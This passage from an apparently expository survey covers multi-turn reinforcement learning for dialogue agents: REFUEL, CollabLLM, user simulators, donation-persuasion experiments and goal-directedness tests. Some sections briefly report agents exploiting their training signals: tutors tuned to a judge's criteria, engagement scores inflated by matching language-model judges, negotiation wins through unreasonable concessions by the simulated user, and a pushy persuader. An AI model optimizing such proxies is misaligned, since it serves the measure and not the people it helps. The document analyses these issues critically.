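When Gemini Ultra compared finished conversations, it preferred the best version of this method to RLHF 71% of the time with the smaller teachers and 86% of the time with the larger ones. Its instructions included many criteria besides whether the student understood the topic, such as whether the teaching was clear and enthusiastic and whether the student felt comfortable asking questions. The method therefore trains teachers to give lessons that meet these criteria, which may or may not be the lessons that teach students the most.

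A second experiment separates the form of the feedback from its source. Shani and colleagues trained two agents to sell cars to a simulated customer. One agent's reward was the sale price. The other never saw the price and was told only which of two negotiations had won, with the higher-priced sale more likely to win. It reached an average price of 57.1 on the task's scale, compared with 58.4 for the agent trained on the price itself. Its feedback was a preference between conversations, but that preference was based on the sale price. So we can't tell from the word "preference" in a training method's name whether the model is learning to please anyone.

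#### The cost of longer comparisons

Comparing two long conversations takes people much more time than comparing two replies. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that widely used preference datasets therefore consist mostly of single exchanges, or of conversations that differ only in their last turn. A reward model trained on such data can score a whole conversation, but it has had little training in telling good conversations from bad ones.

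Li and colleagues address this by generating pairs of conversations that differ throughout. A language model plays both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. In one copy of the conversation, a hidden change to each user message leads the assistant to give a worse answer. They added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and used the new reward model to choose the best of several candidate replies at each turn. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the resulting conversations above those chosen by a reward model trained without the extra pairs. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had also generated the pairs, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's own preferences.

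### REFUEL

A score for a complete conversation doesn't say which reply earned it. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, find out by replaying part of the conversation. Their method, REFUEL, works as follows:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user for up to five turns.
2. The algorithm picks one turn at random and returns to the conversation as it stood there.
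3. The model writes a different reply at that point, and the conversation continues to the end again.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
5. Training changes the probabilities of the two replies to match the difference between the scores.
6. The new model holds new conversations, and the process repeats.

The two conversations are identical up to the chosen turn, so the difference between their final scores is, on average, the difference between the Q-values of the two replies. REFUEL branches only once in each conversation, which avoids the rapid growth in the number of conversations that branching at every turn would cause.

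Suppose y and y′ are the two replies and R and R′ the final scores. Training minimises the squared difference between R − R′ and

(1/η) × [log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) − log(π_new(y′) / π_old(y′))]

The number η sets how far the model may move in one round. The expression has the same structure as in DPO, and the same term cancels because the replies share a history. But the target is now the difference between two futures, each including whatever the user said.

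A single pair gives only a noisy estimate of which reply is better. In the football example, suppose asking always leads to the right answer. A user who meant soccer scores the direct answer 1 and the question 0.9, a difference of −0.1 for asking. A user who meant another sport scores them 0 and 0.9, a difference of 0.9. Minimizing squared error gives the average over users, which is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.3 in favour of asking. REFUEL can keep the size of each difference because it uses scores instead of choices. If the scores come from a reward model trained on win-or-lose choices, some of that information may already be missing.

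#### Learning from its own history

The same procedure addresses a second problem, which Gao and colleagues call *covariate shift*. When developers split recorded conversations into prompts, another model or an earlier version has usually written the previous turns, but in use the trained model continues from its own. If the old assistant never asked customers about beaches, the records contain no answers to that question, and the new model gets no practice in using such answers.

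The experiments vary the horizon and the source of the history separately. Each model started from Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4 compared its replies with those of the original in 500 test conversations. Llama 3.1 70B played the user. The table gives the percentage of wins at each turn:

| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply only, recorded histories | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
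| Last reply only, the model's own histories | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Score at the end of the conversation, recorded histories | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL: score at the end, the model's own histories | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with no extra training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training on the last reply with recorded histories gave the best first turn of the four methods but the worst fourth and fifth turns. REFUEL scored almost 5 points lower than this method on the first turn and about 10 points higher on each of the last two. We would expect this pattern if looking ahead sometimes means accepting a less impressive opening. From the fourth turn on, the REFUEL model also outscored a model almost nine times its size, although the larger model was better on average.

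Extending the horizon and using the model's own histories each raised the average by 2 to 3 points. With 500 conversations, chance alone typically shifts a single win rate by about 2 points, so the individual gains are less certain than the overall pattern.

Gao and colleagues also ran a version in which the user's messages came from a dataset, so the assistant could not influence them. REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons, while training on the last reply with the model's own histories won 73.4%. Some of the benefit of a longer horizon must therefore come from the assistant writing replies that its own later replies can build on.

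### Where the Bayesian picture needs repair

REFUEL multiplies the probability of each reply by the exponential of its Q-value, which looks like the Bayesian update that Korbak, Perez and Buckley used to describe RLHF. Applying that update to a complete conversation would change the probabilities of the user's lines as well as the agent's. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains why this leads to bad decisions.

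In Levine's framework, an agent assumes that everything went well and works out which actions it probably took. If each action has only one possible result, this gives sensible plans. If the results are partly random, the agent also overestimates the chance of lucky events.

Suppose an agent can open with reply A or reply B. After A, half of all users respond in a way that leads to a reward of 1, and the other half in a way that leads to 0. Reply B always leads to 0.6. The original model uses the two equally often, and β = 0.2:

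| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average of exp(reward/β) | 74.7 | 20.1 |
| Probability if we reweight whole conversations | 79% | 21% |
| exp(average reward/β) | 12.2 | 20.1 |
| Probability if we reweight replies by their expected reward | 38% | 62% |

Reweighting whole conversations favours A because the exponential gives its successes very large weights, while the weights of its failures can't fall below zero. The user gives the helpful response in more than 99% of the reweighted conversations that start with A, but would actually give it only half the time. The agent has therefore chosen A as if it could also choose the user's response.

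The resulting policy earns an average reward of 0.521, less than the 0.55 the original model earned without any training. Reweighting the replies by their expected reward earns 0.562. Levine describes the faulty version as optimistic and risk-seeking, and warns that it can have disastrous results.

Developers can correct this by keeping the user's probabilities fixed and updating only the agent's. The value of a reply then includes the ordinary average over what the user might say, as in the Bellman equation. The best policy weights the original probability of each reply by exp(Q/β), where Q is the soft Q-value. For a single reply with a known reward, this is the same as Korbak and colleagues' formula. Their account therefore still holds for conversations, provided that developers apply it to the agent's choices and not to the whole transcript. The result about DPO and tokens avoids the problem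 because adding a token has only one possible outcome, which leaves nothing to average over.

The mistake is easy to make in practice. Suppose a developer generates simulated conversations, keeps only those that earned a reward of 1, and trains the agent to imitate them. In the example, every conversation in the new training set would begin with A.

### Who judges, and when?

Longer horizons don't remove Silver and Sutton's objection that human prejudgement limits what an agent can learn. In their history of the field, RLHF avoided the need for value functions by using human experts in place of machine-estimated values. This is close to the advantage reading, but they present it as a weakness. Their objection implies that if an expert's foresight stands in for a value function, as Knox and colleagues point out it can, the agent inherits the limits of that foresight.

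The evidence comes from fields where a machine can check the result. AlphaZero discovered strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs derived from human work. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker, so no expert had to approve each step.

The ceiling is less clear when people compare finished conversations. A chess expert may dislike a strange move and still recognise checkmate. Likewise, a rater who would have rejected the seller's high opening price can see from the transcript that the sale went well. Comparing whole conversations therefore provides some of what Silver and Sutton want from grounded rewards, as long as the result appears before the conversation ends. With the travel agent, the result appears only later, during the holiday. Someone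 who reads the entire conversation sees a satisfied customer and a booking, but can't see that two small children end up on a beach in 38-degree heat.

Many results can also be measured only by someone's opinion. Li and colleagues consider reward models essential for tasks where no program can verify success, and writing a letter of condolence is one such task. Silver and Sutton accept much of this, since they count people's reports of how things turned out as grounded rewards. They also suggest letting a user's stated goal determine which measurements count. For someone who wants to get fitter, these might be heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then help correct the choice of measurements over time.

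Asking people about a result after they have lived with it is harder to arrange than asking them to compare two replies. The travel company would have to wait until the family came home, ask them about the trip, and work out how much the weather had affected their answer.

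## What have experiments on purposeful dialogue shown?

To isolate the effect of horizon, researchers would train two copies of one model, scoring one on each reply separately and the other on how the whole conversation turned out, with nothing else different. Both copies would then talk to people who wanted something, and the researchers would measure whether those people got it. In practice, researchers have often changed more than the horizon, had a language model play the user, or asked for opinions instead of measuring results, so a reported improvement means little until we know what was compared.

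### Imagined conversations

Hong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the conversations used to train their agent. GPT-3.5 first listed kinds of people who might use the service. For each kind, it wrote a complete conversation in which the agent succeeded or failed, as instructed. It then revised the conversation so that the customer didn't reveal everything at once and ended in a mood that fitted the result. The idea is that a language model can write plausible conversations of this kind even if it can't conduct one optimally. The researchers then used ILQL to train GPT-2, a much smaller model, on the revised conversations.

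Twelve people talked to this agent and to GPT-3.5 itself, which had instructions to gather information about the user. In one task the agent explained a concept from reinforcement learning at the user's level. In the other it recommended holiday activities from a list of 18. The participants gave marks out of five:

| | Teaching: prompted GPT-3.5 | Teaching: trained GPT-2 | Travel: prompted GPT-3.5 | Travel: trained GPT-2 |
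|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplished the task | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Natural conversation | 2.3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Useful questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 2.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 |

GPT-3.5 did ask questions, but tended to put them in long lists. In a further test with 50 simulated travellers, GPT-3.5's messages averaged 118 tokens, compared with 43 for the small agent. The participants may have liked the small agent partly because its messages were shorter.

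Each simulated traveller had an activity that it was supposed to enjoy, so recommendations could also be scored as right or wrong. The trained agent's first recommendation was right 44% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. By the end of the conversation, which could last 15 messages, the figures were 86% and 82%, a difference of two travellers out of 50. Asking questions first clearly helped the trained agent avoid wrong suggestions, whereas GPT-3.5 usually found the right activity by suggesting several. Hong and colleagues think the simulated travellers made the task too easy, since they often stated plainly what they liked, while real people may not know.

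The two agents differed in size, training data and training method, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the horizon. A second comparison comes closer. The researchers trained two more copies of GPT-2 on the same imagined conversations, one to imitate all of them and the other to imitate only the successful ones. They then posed as difficult users, such as a student who overestimates what they know, and showed the resulting conversations to the participants. Satisfaction with the ILQL agent was 3.7 for teaching and 3.4 for travel, while neither imitator scored above 1.9. When a traveller worried about the cost of a suggestion, the ILQL agent offered cheaper options. The agent that had imitated successes promised to respect the budget but offered nothing cheaper.

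The researchers picked these situations because they expected imitation to fail in them. They expected the methods to perform about equally well in ordinary conversations. The methods differ in how the agent learns from a conversation's final result, not in whether they use a short or long horizon, because selecting successful conversations to imitate already uses that result.

### Scoring a reply by what follows

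Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, put the horizon into the reward itself. Suppose the conversation so far is h, the model's reply is m, and the user's goal is g. The reward for the reply is

MR(m | h, g) = average of R(h, m, f | g) over possible futures f

where f stands for the turns that follow. In practice, a user simulator and the model continue the conversation a few times, the formula R scores each continuation, and the reply gets the average. This estimates the Q-value of the reply, assuming that the model goes on talking as it does now. The score for a conversation is

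R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's mark

Task success is measured by comparing the finished work with a known answer, for instance by running the program. The middle term penalises text that the user has to read or write. λ sets the weight of this penalty, which is capped at 1. A language model scores the last term from 0 to 1 for qualities such as how engaging the conversation was. The reward therefore combines the result of the task with a judgement of the text.

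Simulating every conversation to its end would cost too much, so the researchers look only w turns ahead. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way for three tasks: writing a document, solving a programming problem and solving a hard maths problem. The comparison was with the same model before training, both as it was and with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. The table shows the version trained with DPO on new conversations:

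| | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document: word overlap with the intended article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Document: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Programming: interactivity | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues summarise the gains over the prompted model as 18.5% in task performance, 46.3% in interactivity and 13.3% in conversational efficiency. These are relative changes, so the improvement in maths from 12.5% to 16.5% counts as a gain of 32%, although the model still fails most of the problems. The large rise in interactivity is less surprising than it looks, because the training reward included a language model's rating of engagement, and another language model then measured interactivity.

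#### Looking zero turns ahead

In the paper's most informative experiment, Wu and colleagues set w to zero. The model, the simulator and the formula for R stayed the same, but the formula scored the conversation as soon as the reply was complete. They compared this version with versions that looked one, two or three turns ahead. They also tested two other immediate rewards, helpfulness as judged by a language model and task success alone. On document writing, looking ahead produced documents closer to the intended article, with less text to read and more interaction. The benefit generally grew with w, and they chose two turns as a compromise between benefit and cost.

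The CollabLLM test isolates the effect of horizon better than the other experiments here. The double-turn preference experiment also scored questions by what came next, but it changed the source of the score too. The CollabLLM test, however, covered only one task and used simulated users.

One of the paper's examples shows why the extra turns matter. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words with a particular software library. Reply A supplies a program that assumes the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed. Reply B asks about these choices. The helpfulness judge rates A higher because it looks more complete. Both replies score zero on task success, since A's program is wrong and B contains no program. On the full formula with w = 0, B scores slightly higher for being short and engaging. With two or three turns of look-ahead, B scores much higher because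 the user's answers lead to a program that passes every test.

With a horizon of zero, the result in the world was the same for a question as for a wrong answer. The small preference for B came only from the length penalty and the judge's score.

After training on programming, the model also asked for clarification more often on other material. In a separate test about short passages of text, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but answered only 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. Averaged over the two kinds of question, it chose correctly 63% of the time, up from 53%, so it had learned something about when to ask as well as a general tendency to ask more.

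#### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each worked for at least eight turns with CollabLLM, the untrained model or the prompted one, without knowing which. The paper reports that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Participants spent 10.4% less time with it than with the untrained model and 15.6% less than with the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of the other two rose. Some people complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

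The time saved is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But the writers rated their own documents, and no independent reader compared them. More importantly for the question of horizon, nobody in this study used the version with w = 0. The study shows that CollabLLM's training helped, but some of the benefit could have come from any training on the same tasks, including training that scored each reply immediately.

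### What does training over many turns improve?

A higher score at the end of a conversation could mean that the model makes better choices throughout, or only at certain moments. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined which of these happens. Their tasks have no human participant and involve programming, software tools, databases and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. They trained models with GRPO, mostly on whether the whole task succeeded, and compared each with the same model before training.

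For the step-by-step comparison, they put both versions of a four-billion-parameter model in the same situation, sampled 16 actions from each and averaged their quality. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of situations in programming and 42.8% in FrozenLake. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, the trained version did better in 67.3% of situations in programming and 65.7% in FrozenLake. It also finished more of these tasks, with success rising from 22.9% to 38.5% in programming and from 38.6% to 51.3% in FrozenLake.

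In programming, the poor early choices could be far-sighted, like the clarifying question that looks worse than an answer. The researchers scored each step by the share of tests its code passed, so a rough first attempt, written to find out what goes wrong, would get a low mark. But for FrozenLake they calculated exact Q-values, which count any later benefit of a move, and the trained model still chose no better on average. Its advantage there must come mainly from recovering well after things go wrong.

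Recovery takes time, and the benefit of training shrank when the researchers allowed fewer turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks that a model solved in at least one of eight attempts:

| Share of the usual turn limit | Programming, before training | Programming, after | FrozenLake, before training | FrozenLake, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| 50% | 43.5 | 48.0 | 49.1 | 55.1 |
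| 75% | 47.3 | 56.0 | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 72.4 |

With a quarter of the usual limit, the trained model did worse than the original. Similarly, REFUEL did worse on the first turn of a conversation but better on later turns.

Zhu and colleagues propose varying the turn limit during training as a simple remedy. The reward stays the same, but a task that runs out of turns earns nothing, so early mistakes matter more. Averaged over their tasks and models, this raised success by 7.5 percentage points when the model had a quarter of the usual turns, without hurting performance at the full limit. The result suggests that the turn limit in training should match how long the other side will wait. For example, an agent trained on patient partners may lose a customer who leaves after two unhelpful messages.

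It is unclear how far this carries over to dialogue. Unlike a program that fails its tests, a failed conversation can't always be retried, because an annoyed customer may not come back. The study also compares conversation-length training with no further training, so it doesn't show whether training on single steps would have improved the early choices more.

### Simulated users are too easy

Most of these systems learned from simulated people, and several researchers have asked how well that prepares them for real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, with 451 people. They kept the same agent and the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

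The simulated customers were more polite, more alike and better organised than the human ones. They tended to give all their details at the start and seldom expressed real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried another approach, whereas people pushed back. On a scale from 0 to 100 for resemblance to human users, one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, while the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. The human participants were playing customers from written instructions, so the gap might be larger with customers who have real money at stake.

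These faults could bias an experiment on clarifying questions in either direction. Questions are less useful than they would be with people if simulated users volunteer every detail, but they are also less of a burden if those users answer every one patiently. Which effect is stronger will depend on the simulator, so a result with one simulator is weak evidence about how often an assistant should ask.

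Zhou and colleagues also found that the two sources of reward can diverge. τ-bench automatically checks whether the database ends up in the right state, but the result bore little relation to people's opinions of the conversation, including how efficient and natural it was and whether they would use the agent again. Simulators' ratings were also a poor substitute for people's. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

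#### Does the simulator affect what the assistant learns?

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulator and kept the assistant, the reward and the training method fixed. Each assistant started as a three-billion-parameter model and learned from conversations of up to five exchanges. Language models scored each whole conversation using information about what the user wanted, which the assistant did not have. One simulator was a language model instructed to behave like a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

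The researchers then had 283 people use the resulting assistants to write the same kinds of document that Wu and colleagues had used. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, so the training made no difference that people could detect. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained one and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

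The unsuccessful role-play training looked successful when the assistant was tested with the simulator it had trained on, where its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the realistic simulator it scored 72.9, while the assistant trained on that simulator scored 82.5. Using a larger model for the role-play brought no significant improvement, but enlarging the realistic simulator helped. Testing an assistant only on the simulator it trained with could therefore show a large gain that real users would not notice.

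Training with a role-playing simulator can still work, as CollabLLM learned from one and did better with people. Wu and colleagues partly based their reward on a comparison with a known document, while Suh and colleagues relied on language models' scores alone. The comparison may have given CollabLLM a more reliable signal to learn from.

The test used by Suh and colleagues may also understate the value of planning. At every turn, people chose between replies from two assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. The win rates therefore measure preferences between single replies, and neither assistant controlled the conversation for long. An assistant that opened with a question so that it could give a better third reply would often have lost the first comparison, and might never have had the chance to use the answer.

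*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a user simulator that also rates each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view. Assistants trained on these ratings satisfied more items on a benchmark's checklists than assistants trained on a separate judge's scores, and the training took less computing power. However, because the simulator produces both the user's words and the reward, inaccuracies in how it models users would distort both.

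#### Users who resist

Developers can also train the simulated user to be difficult, instead of making it imitate real users more closely. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the agent and the simulated user against each other. A separate model estimates the user's beliefs, desires and intentions after each turn. The agent earns reward when it guesses these mental states accurately and when they move towards a target, such as an intention to donate. Because the user is rewarded when its mental states don't move, it could earn reward by refusing everything, so a judge also checks whether each of its responses is reasonable for someone in that state of mind.

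The same judge provides a stricter measure of success. A conversation passes only if the agent reaches its goal and the user behaved reasonably up to that point. These are the results, in per cent, for agents with four billion parameters. "Soft" and "hard" describe how difficult the simulated user was for the agent:

| Task | Soft user: success | Soft user: success that passes | Hard user: success | Hard user: success that passes |
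|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading someone to donate | 85.9 | 55.6 | 78.8 | 56.6 |
| Emotional support | 99.0 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Negotiating a price | 68.9 | 7.3 | 62.1 | 25.9 |
| Empathetic conversation | 9.2 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

In the donation task, an agent trained only by imitation succeeded 61.6% of the time with soft users and 57.6% with hard ones, so the new method was clearly better by this measure. In negotiation, however, about nine in ten of its successes with the soft seller failed the check, mostly because the seller had made concessions for no good reason.

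Training a simulated user to be difficult doesn't guarantee that it will be. That soft seller had been trained to resist, yet it was easier to bargain with than the seller that only imitated people, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues reversed the labels for this task.

The check is strict because one unreasonable response disqualifies any conversation that succeeds within six exchanges, and the negotiations averaged fewer than five. But nearly all the emotional support conversations passed under the same rule, so strictness alone can't explain the collapse. In the donation task, human annotators agreed with the judge on 91.8% of the responses they labelled. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't establish how the agent would perform with real users. The experiment also changes the opponent and the training method together, so it isn't a test of horizon.

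In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise keep an explicit record of the simulated user's state of mind, so they can return to the same moment in a conversation and try several strategies, each worded in several ways. Their trained 14-billion-parameter model performed about as well as planning systems built on GPT-5.5 when a language model scored their conversations with simulated users. In the simulator, users can change their beliefs only when the agent tries to influence them, not when it asks a question, although real people sometimes change their minds while working out an answer. The designers' theory of conversation therefore becomes part of what the agent learns, as it did in Meituan's simulated sales calls.

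### What happens with real people and real money?

Levine's group did run one experiment in which success cost the participants money. For *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) started with 1,017 conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to give up to $2 to the charity Save the Children. Few of these persuaders were very good. The researchers reasoned that a mistake is easier to identify after seeing how the other person reacted, so they gave GPT-3.5 each finished conversation and asked what the persuader should have said instead at certain points. Another model wrote a plausible continuation from each improved line, and GPT-3.5 estimated the donation that would have followed.

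The researchers had noticed that ordinary language models made the donors too agreeable, so they trained the model that wrote the continuations on the human conversations. They trained a second version on the least successful quarter of those conversations to represent difficult donors. The rewritten conversations made the dataset five times as large, and the researchers then used ILQL to train an agent based on LLaMA 7B.

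Fifteen people talked to the agents and could keep whatever they didn't donate. The researchers also ran 400 conversations per agent with simulated donors, some of them unfriendly or sceptical. The average agreed donations were:

| Agent | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, choosing a strategy before each reply | $0.51 | $0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, simulating possible continuations before each reply | $0.42 | $0.35 |
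| LLaMA, imitating the best human conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| LLaMA, imitating the best rewritten conversations | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| LLaMA, ILQL on conversations imagined from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| LLaMA, ILQL with rewritten conversations | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The new agent came first in both columns, leading the runner-up by 21 cents with simulated donors but by 5 cents with people. Donations from people who talked to this agent had a standard deviation of 75 cents, so a 5-cent lead would be well within what chance produces, even if every participant talked to each agent three times. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would have taken roughly 3,000 conversations with each agent.

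The most useful comparison is between the two agents that learned from rewritten conversations, because they started from the same model. ILQL raised 57 cents, and imitation of the best conversations raised 35 cents. Hong, Lin and colleagues suggest that seeing only successes made the imitator too optimistic, so it became pushy after a refusal. This fits the earlier warning about training on lucky conversations, though with so few people the 22-cent difference could also be partly luck. Again, both agents learned from the results of whole conversations, so the experiment compares ways of using a long horizon but doesn't test whether having one helps.

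In a companion experiment on counselling, fifteen people each chose a problem, such as a job crisis, and discussed it with each agent. Their self-reported distress fell by an average of 1.7 points on a five-point scale with the new agent and by 1.1 to 1.4 points with the others. Because participants picked their problems from an existing dataset and repeated the same one every time, the fall may reflect how convincing the conversation was more than relief from a real worry.

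None of these experiments gave people an exam after a lesson. Shani and colleagues and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested their tutors on simulated students, and the people GPT-2 taught about reinforcement learning gave ratings. The calls to NJFun had provided firmer evidence years earlier, though the comparison was mainly with random choices.

A technical support desk, Levine's example, could run the missing test by randomly assigning callers to two assistants. Both would start from the same model and receive the same reward for a repaired fault, but one would be trained to look one reply ahead and the other to look ahead to the end of the call. The desk could then count how many people called again about the same problem. If 30% did so with one assistant and 27% with the other, about 3,500 callers per assistant would usually be enough to detect the difference.

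## Do language models already pursue goals when they talk?

If language models already pursued goals when they talked, developers would have less reason to train them on whole conversations. Whether models do this depends on what counts as having a goal. Psychologists have a test for goal-directedness that relies only on behaviour.

### A test from animal psychology

*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* credits the psychologists Dickinson and Balleine with the definition behind the test. An action is goal-directed if it depends on both knowledge of its result and that result's current value. An experimenter can change either one and see whether the behaviour changes.

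*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how to test whether an animal's action is goal-directed. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets, and the experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it is full. If it now presses the lever less, the pressing depended on the value of the pellets. The experimenter can also give the rat pellets whether or not it presses. A goal-directed rat again presses less, because pressing no longer makes a difference. A *habit* is an action that a familiar situation triggers regardless of what the result is now worth.

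The same test would work on a chatbot in the middle of a negotiation. Suppose it is selling a sofa for somebody who moves out on Friday. Its instructions are to get a good price and have the sofa collected before then, so it has been offering the buyer money off for collection by Thursday. Then a new message arrives from the seller:

| Message | What has changed | What a goal-directed chatbot does |
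|---|---|---|
| "I'm not moving until June now." | Early collection has lost its value | Stops offering money off for it |
| "The buyer has a van on Wednesday and can't come any other day." | The discount no longer affects the collection day | Stops offering money off for it |
| "The covers are washable." | Nothing that affects the collection day | Carries on as before |

None of the messages mentions discounts, so the chatbot has to work out the consequences itself. A developer can start identical copies from the same point in the conversation and give each a different message. The first reply after the message is the clearest evidence, because the buyer hasn't reacted yet. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) explains that even a heavily trained animal soon stops working for a reward it no longer wants if the reward keeps arriving. Experimenters therefore withhold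 the reward during the test, so the animal has to rely on what it already knows.

A failure wouldn't prove that the chatbot was acting out of habit. Balleine and Dezfouli warn that an animal may fail because it is confused or forgetful. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the experimenter doesn't reduce the value of the result enough. The developer should also ask the chatbot when the seller is moving. If it says Friday, it has lost track of the message, and its discounts are weak evidence about its goals.

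Passing a test is also ambiguous, since a language model may respond as a person would simply because its training text describes how people respond (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026, *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*). Ben-Zion and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after a relaxation exercise. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies to predict a person's scores after reading the same texts. The models predicted the direction and size of both changes, so GPT-4's scores can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of familiar text.

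For somebody who only wants to sell a sofa, it may not matter whether a chatbot is pursuing a goal or copying what sellers do. A chatbot that drops the discount at the right moment is useful either way. The difference should matter more in situations that people have seldom written about.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to the second part of the test. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to cross a grid presented as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

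In a third grid, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Its behaviour therefore depended largely on what the key was for, but it also favoured the route with the key when the key was useless. These were separate grids, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would do if the door disappeared partway through a run.

### Training for a goal can produce a habit

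Levine calls a system "goal-directed" if it chooses its utterances to bring about a result, and recommends training it on that result. Such a system can still fail the psychologists' test, which requires its behaviour to change when the result loses its value.

Balleine and Dezfouli describe how computational accounts separate goals from habits. They compare goal-directed action to *model-based* reinforcement learning, in which the agent uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, and habit to *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which the agent relies on estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring. Implicit language Q-learning, the method from Levine's group, is model-free in this sense.

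Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train the sofa seller on conversations in which early collection always earned a reward, so that offering a discount gets a high Q-value. If a new message in the transcript shows that the seller's move has been postponed, that value doesn't automatically fall. The network could learn to take the message into account, but it would probably need training conversations in which the goal varied. Levine's other proposal, planning ahead by using a language model to predict the listener's responses, should cope better, because the planner could keep its predictions about the buyer and score them according to what the seller now wants.

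Schulz and Scheuber propose, but have not run, an experiment that could detect such habits. The experimenter would train one copy of an agent briefly to earn a reward and an identical copy for much longer, then make the reward worthless and test both without feedback. If only the copy trained longer kept performing the rewarded actions, and it still knew what they led to, that would point to habit. Longer training might not have this effect, since Schulz and Scheuber also cite five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining. But a company that has rewarded a sales agent for thousands of successful calls should still check whether the agent stops selling when a sale is no longer wanted.

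### Imitating people who want something

The argument that imitation is enough starts from the fact that most text was written to achieve something. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can predict such text better if it infers what the author believes and wants. For example, a seller who has to move by Friday writes differently from one who can wait. Once a model has inferred the seller's situation from the text so far, that inference affects what it writes next. A prompt that describes a determined seller can therefore lead the model to write like one, without any training on sales.

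Andreas demonstrates part of this with an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements and written by one of three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes both sets, including any contradictions. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text without labels for author type. By the fifth token, a simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

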